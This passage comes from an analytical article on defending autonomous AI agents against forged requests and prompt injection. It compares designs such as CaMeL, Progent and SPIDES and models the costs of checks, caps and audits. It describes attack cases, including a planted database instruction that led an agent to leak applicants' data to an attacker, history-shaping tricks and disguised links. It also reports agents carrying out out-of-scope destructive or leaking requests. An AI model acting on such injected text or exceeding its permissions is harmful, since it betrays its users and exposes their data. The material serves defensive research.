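Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios involving email, code, project management and finance. In each one, a user let the agent act on a certain kind of request from another person, without saying what the permission excluded. That person then asked for something the permission didn't cover. Some of these requests were no riskier than the permitted ones, but 129 involved destroying something, impersonating someone or leaking data. The agent received the unpermitted request either straight away or after handling between one and ten legitimate ones.

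| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

History reduced over-compliance with little or no increase in under-compliance, which few defences in this field have managed. The agents carried out 91.6% to 95.0% of in-scope requests without history and 93.0% to 94.0% with it. The benefit was much larger for Claude than for the other two models, which still carried out about a quarter of the out-of-scope requests.

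The test didn't include unusual but legitimate requests. A new employee has no earlier refunds, and someone who has claimed only train fares may one day need to claim a flight. An agent that relies heavily on history will tend to block such requests, so an unfamiliar request should lead to another check rather than a refusal.

The history of the receiving account can also help expose fraud. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked for a freeze on that account a month earlier because of another fraud, so the receiving bank queried the transfer with the city's bank, which then recalled it. The fraudster couldn't remove the earlier report from the bank's records, despite being able to write anything in an email to the city.

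### When an attacker helps write the history

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes early exchanges may shift what the agent treats as normal and then ask for more. They didn't test this, but in the similar case of Ash's constitution, a seemingly harmless document came first and the harmful rules came later.

A claimant might ask the agent to pay a small refund just before the approval arrives, and then make sure the approval does arrive. After six such claims, "approval to follow" could look like the usual arrangement to the agent, and the claimant could then submit a seventh for which no approval comes.

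An agent can also read too much into a good record. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that a claim is forged and halves that chance after every refund that causes no trouble. After ten refunds of $20, it would put the chance at about 0.001%. That is below the 0.005% limit for sending $20,000 without a check, and the claimant only had to submit ten small, honest claims to get there. The agent should not treat the ten refunds as independent evidence about a much larger payment, because a patient thief would have behaved the same way.

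One safeguard is to let the agent use past dealings to restrict what it may do, but never to expand it. After twelve refunds to one account, the agent would have reason to question a refund to a new account, but after six late approvals it would still need approval. Under this rule, the agent will sometimes block a practice the user has come to accept, until the user updates the written policy.

### "The client will leave today"

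Records are least useful for claims about what will happen if the agent doesn't act. Suppose the earlier meeting request, about a client who has been waiting since Monday, adds that the client will leave today. A customer database can show that the client exists, and the inbox may contain a message from Monday. But the claim that the client will leave is a prediction about a decision the client may not have made yet, and even a written threat could be a bluff.

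The outcome often doesn't show whether the claim was true either. If the agent confirms the meeting and the client stays, nobody learns whether the client would otherwise have left. The organisation can audit last year's refunds to see which approvals were false, but it can't audit appeals of this kind the same way.

The details that match the records can make the rest of the email look more convincing than it should. An attacker who has read the Monday message can mention it alongside an invented deadline. If an attacker could easily have known a detail, finding it in the records barely changes the chance that the email is genuine.

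The user could write down in advance how much each client matters, so that the agent needn't rely on the opinion of someone who warns that a client is about to leave. This would help the agent judge how much is at stake if the warning is true, but the agent would still have no way to check whether it is true.

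## Handling requests that no check can settle

Suppose the refund agent's organisation has all three kinds of check in place. Department heads sign approvals, the agent can message them, and it can search records that claimants can't edit. Some claims are still out of reach:

| Claim | Attestation | Asking the user | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender: who wrote this? | Settles it, if the sender has a key | Partly: someone may recognise the request | Partly: a directory shows only that such a person exists |
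| Authority: did the head approve? | Settles it, if she signed | Settles it | Partly: a missing entry may just be late |
| Scope: does the approval cover this payment? | Partly: only if the signed text is specific | Settles it | Partly: only if the entry is specific |
| Facts: did the trip happen? | Cannot reach it | Partly: only what the person knows | Partly: only what someone else recorded |
| Interests: would paying early serve the organisation? | Cannot reach it | Partly: preferences, but not predictions | Partly: only preferences already in writing |
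| Timing: is the approval still valid, and is the deadline real? | Partly: an expiry date, but not an outsider's deadline | Partly: her own approval, but not an outsider's deadline | Partly: entries lag behind events |

A fully autonomous agent can't use the middle column when it decides, so it has almost no way to judge interests. Even "settles it" is true only if nobody has stolen the key, taken over the account or altered the record.

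### Why coverage doesn't add up

Coverage is the share of cases that a check can settle. Take the earlier costs of $200 for paying a forged claim, $10 for blocking a genuine one and $1 for a check, and suppose 1% of requests are forged. An agent that pays every claim loses an average of $2.00 per request. Now add a check that gives the right answer for 70% of requests and no answer for the other 30%, which the agent pays anyway. If forgeries fall evenly across all requests, the average cost is

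$1.00 + 0.30 × $2.00 = $1.60.

If forgers learn which claims the check can't settle and send only those, every forgery gets through. The cost rises to $1.00 + $2.00 = $3.00, which is worse than having no check. Refusing the unsettled claims would raise the cost further, to $3.97, because it would wrongly block 29.7% of all requests.

The check is worth using only while fewer than half of all forgeries are claims it does not cover. The share of last year's ordinary claims that it covered is therefore a poor measure of its value. This calculation assumes that forgers send as many claims as before, but some will give up if the claims the check does not cover are harder to fake.

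A second check may add little. Suppose the agent runs it only on the 30% of requests that the first check could not settle. If it settles 70% of those, 9% of forgeries remain unsettled and the total cost falls from $1.60 to $1.48. If it fails on the same requests as the first, the organisation spends another 30 cents without settling any more requests, and the total rises to $1.90.

Checks often fail together because they depend on the same account or database. If the department head uses one password for her signing software, her messages and the approval log, a thief who has it can forge a claim, sign it, confirm it and log it, and all three checks will pass. The corollary to the impossibility theorem implies that more checks help only if they distinguish a genuine claim from a forged one, which another check behind the same password wouldn't do.

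### A worker who will sometimes be deceived

An organisation can limit the harm from forged claims even if some will always get through. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards for late deliveries or faulty goods. Some customers will lie to the worker, perhaps claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and some may make threats. The company gives the worker rules, but because it expects some lies to succeed, it also uses ordinary software to limit the refunds a worker can give and to flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and to build those.

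OpenAI applies this idea to ChatGPT by looking for a source, a way for an attacker to influence the agent, combined with a sink, a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. One safeguard, Safe Url, detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url can do this without determining whether the message behind the request was honest.

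The comparison with a human worker is useful but misses two differences. A message that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others, while a lie that fools one worker might not fool another, so limits for agents should cover all copies together. A worker who reaches a limit can call a supervisor, but a fully autonomous agent has to leave the claim waiting.

### Spending caps and part payments

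A cap on payments reduces the losses from over-compliance but not how often it happens. A limit on each payment does little against a forger who splits a large theft into small claims. A daily limit of $2,000 on all unconfirmed refunds combined works better, because the organisation can lose at most $2,000 before the next daily review.

Honest claimants may have to wait when many claims arrive together. If twelve employees return from a conference and each claims $200, two will have to wait until the next day. A forger could also use up the day's allowance with ten false claims and leave everyone else waiting. A separate, smaller limit for each claimant makes this harder, unless the forger can pose as ten people.

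The agent could also pay part of a doubtful claim at once. Suppose it pays $50 immediately and holds the other $150 until someone confirms the approval. If the early payment spares a genuine claimant $6 of the $10 cost of being blocked, the expected costs are:

| Chance that the claim is forged | Pay $200 | Pay $50 now | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | $4.46 | $9.90 |
| 8% | $16.00 | $7.68 | $9.20 |
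| 20% | $40.00 | $13.20 | $8.00 |

Part payment costs the least when the chance of forgery is between about 2.6% and 10.7%. It reduces the harm from both errors, although genuine claimants still have to wait for most of their money. It also gives forgers a reason to send many small claims if they discover that the first $50 is easy to get. Many actions, such as confirming a meeting, can't be divided this way.

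### Delays, drafts and recovery

Another option is to approve the payment but hold it for a day and notify the department head. Suppose half of all forgeries are discovered during the hold. If 1% of claims are forged, the hold saves an average of $1.00 per $200 claim, so it is worth doing only if a day's wait costs a genuine claimant less than about $1.01. For a $20,000 transfer with the same risk, the hold saves an average of $100. Delays therefore suit large payments much better than small ones. A hold doesn't help if nobody reads the notice and no new evidence can arrive in time.

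Reversible methods also reduce the harm from over-compliance. The organisation could add refunds to the next month's salary instead of wiring them, so that it can correct them until payday, though this would hurt employees who need the money sooner. Disclosing a password or medical record can't be made reversible in this way, because the recipient can keep a copy.

For messages, the agent can draft a reply and leave it for the user to send. A forged request then does no harm unless the user sends the reply, but a genuine correspondent has to wait until the user sends it. Drafts also bring back approval fatigue.

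A later audit can catch forgeries that the agent missed. It doesn't delay honest claimants, though they have to keep their receipts and answer questions. The organisation can recover money from a dishonest employee more easily than from an anonymous outsider. The FBI froze 58% of the money in the fraud cases where it tried to. If the organisation could recover the same share, its loss on a forged $200 claim would fall to $84, and the limit for paying without a check would rise from 4.8% to 10.6%. That recovery rate is probably optimistic for a small refund that nobody looks into for a month.

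Audits should include refusals as well as payments. By reviewing refused claims, the organisation can find employees whom the agent wrongly turned away and pay them late, which reduces the harm from under-compliance. It can also estimate how often the agent makes that mistake, which it can't learn from its payment records.

### Permissions that are too narrow

An organisation can prevent some harm by giving the agent fewer powers. If a refund agent can pay only accounts already on the payroll, a stranger can't get money sent elsewhere, whatever their email claims. But an employee who has changed banks will have to wait, and a visiting speaker who isn't on the payroll won't get a refund at all.

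Narrow permissions are harder to set when nobody knows in advance what a task will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way. One defence, Tool Filter, chooses the relevant tools at the start and removes the rest. Another, Progent, sets rules for each tool and updates them as the agent works. The results with GPT-4o, now an old model, show how much useful work each one prevented:

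| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed irrelevant at first but turned out to be essential. Progent's mistakes built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent still completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence.

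These attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that looked strong on such tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested Progent against a message written to get around it. Progent had cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The study used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often.

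### Planning before reading

Isolation restricts what an outsider's text can influence. A well-known design from 2025, CaMeL, builds on developer Simon Willison's idea of using two language models, only one of which can plan actions. It works in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's instruction, but no outside content, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and extracts the values that the program needs.
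3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can apply security policies before each tool call.

For a refund, the program might open the email, get the amount and account number from the second model, look for the claim in the approval log, and pay if it finds an entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, the second model may try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything, and the program has no step for forwarding files.

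Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded.

How much useful work CaMeL prevents depends on the model and the task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code to handle results before they are available, and stronger models seem to do this better.

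Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap between agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and pasted a summary into its request to a notification agent. All three agents used CaMeL, but the notification agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user. It sent the applicants' details to Julie and also emailed them to the attacker.

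Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. In the professional tasks, the extension reduced the share of work completed by a further 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, so the test was too easy to show much about the strongest models.

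Isolation also depends on knowing which text to trust. Narisetty and colleagues point out that someone can trick a user into pasting in outside text, so the usual assumption that everything from the user is trustworthy can fail. If a manager copies a claimant's email into an instruction to the refund agent, the planning model will treat the claimant's words as the manager's.

### When the plan ought to change

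Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a defence that removes all dependence on outside content will block a refund even when the approval is real. This is only partly true of CaMeL, because its plans can contain branches. The planning model could write a program that issues the refund if the email reports the head's approval. The email's claim of approval would then affect the decision, whether the approval was real or forged.

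Isolation limits what a forger can gain from the refund email, though it doesn't remove the tradeoff. The forger might get a refund that the plan already allowed, but can't add a step that copies the payroll file. With a spending cap as well, the worst result of a false email is fairly small.

The objection is stronger when the agent can't know the next step until it reads something. Suppose a supplier replies that the invoice must now go through a new website, where the agent has to log in first. A program written before the reply arrived won't include these steps. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in this way. On their own benchmark, where all 60 tasks require it, CaMeL let no attacks through but completed none of the tasks with any of four models.

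The zero may exaggerate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, did not test CaMeL on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each set of tasks. Even so, a fixed plan is clearly a much greater drawback when the work is unpredictable.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are also unfair to isolation. The comparisons let the undefended agent take every action freely, but an organisation that cared about security would make it ask a person before each important one. A fully autonomous agent has nobody to ask, so it is fairer to compare how much each design can do safely on its own.

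### Letting the agent look

Some newer designs let the agent read outside text but restrict what it can do afterwards. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that use a web browser. Website operators label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list who may receive any private data in it. Like Prudentia, SPIDES keeps untrusted text in sealed variables. The agent can open one if it needs to, but afterwards it must get approval for any click that might use the user's account.

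The researchers tested SPIDES against an unusually strong attacker. In most of the attacks, the attacker could choose the model's output once the model had read the attacker's text, so the result didn't depend on the model resisting persuasion. None of the 56 attacks succeeded with any of five models. With SPIDES, the models completed between 67.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 86.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of harmless tasks. Without a defence, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 91% and Opus only about 58%, partly because Opus's provider's safety filters refused tasks with visible passwords or phishing messages.

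These completion rates include tasks that needed a person's approval. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers granted every request on the harmless tasks. In the attack tests, they assumed a reviewer who could always recognise an unsafe request, which real reviewers often can't. An agent running unattended would have to abandon any task that needed approval. SPIDES also relies on website operators to label their pages correctly.

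### False values in a fixed plan

An agent that ignores an attacker's instructions can still be misled by the attacker's false data. Zverev and colleagues tested UCM, a design in which a second model may return only restricted answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but between 43% and 63% of attacks that supplied false data succeeded, depending on the model. There were only six such attacks, so the percentages are rough.

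*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives an example of why restricting the type of answer doesn't help. A user asks an agent to install a plugin, and a planted link leads to a malicious copy. The link is the type of answer the plan requires. Similarly, a thief's bank account number looks like any other account number.

False information can also determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write programs for operating a computer without letting it see the screen. The programs had to allow for many possible situations and contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of ordinary agents. But an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click on the advertisement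 while following its own plan for closing such notices.

### Fixed prohibitions

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, restricts combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these:

- it processes untrusted input,
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data,
- it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

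The refund agent reads emails from strangers, looks up bank details and sends money. Removing any one of these abilities rules out some legitimate work. If it accepts claims only through a secure staff form, outside speakers can't email their claims. If it can't see private records, it can't compare the account number in a claim with the one on file, which is one of its best ways of catching forgeries. If it can't make payments, someone else has to make them.

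Splitting the work into two sessions, one to read the emails and one to make the payments, would technically satisfy the rule. But if the first session passes the claimant's words to the second as instructions, the attacker has the same opportunity as in the experiment with the job applicants.

Other prohibitions apply to a single type of action. In Claude Code's auto mode, "hard denies" cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and Anthropic designed the automated reviewer never to approve such actions. A user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

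A ban on sending code to outsiders would stop a developer's agent from sharing code with a contractor who needs it. A ban on sending identity documents would block one of the innocent cases that Siu and colleagues constructed, in which a user needs to send passport and bank details to an agency they hired to apply for a visa.

A ban can still be the cheaper choice when the possible loss is large enough. If leaking a secret would cost $1 million and wrongly blocking a transfer would cost $100, the agent should send the secret only when the chance of forgery is below about 0.01%. It will rarely have evidence that strong, so a ban on sending secrets would change few of its decisions and would prevent attackers from persuading it to make an exception. A ban on $200 refunds would stop the agent from doing its job.
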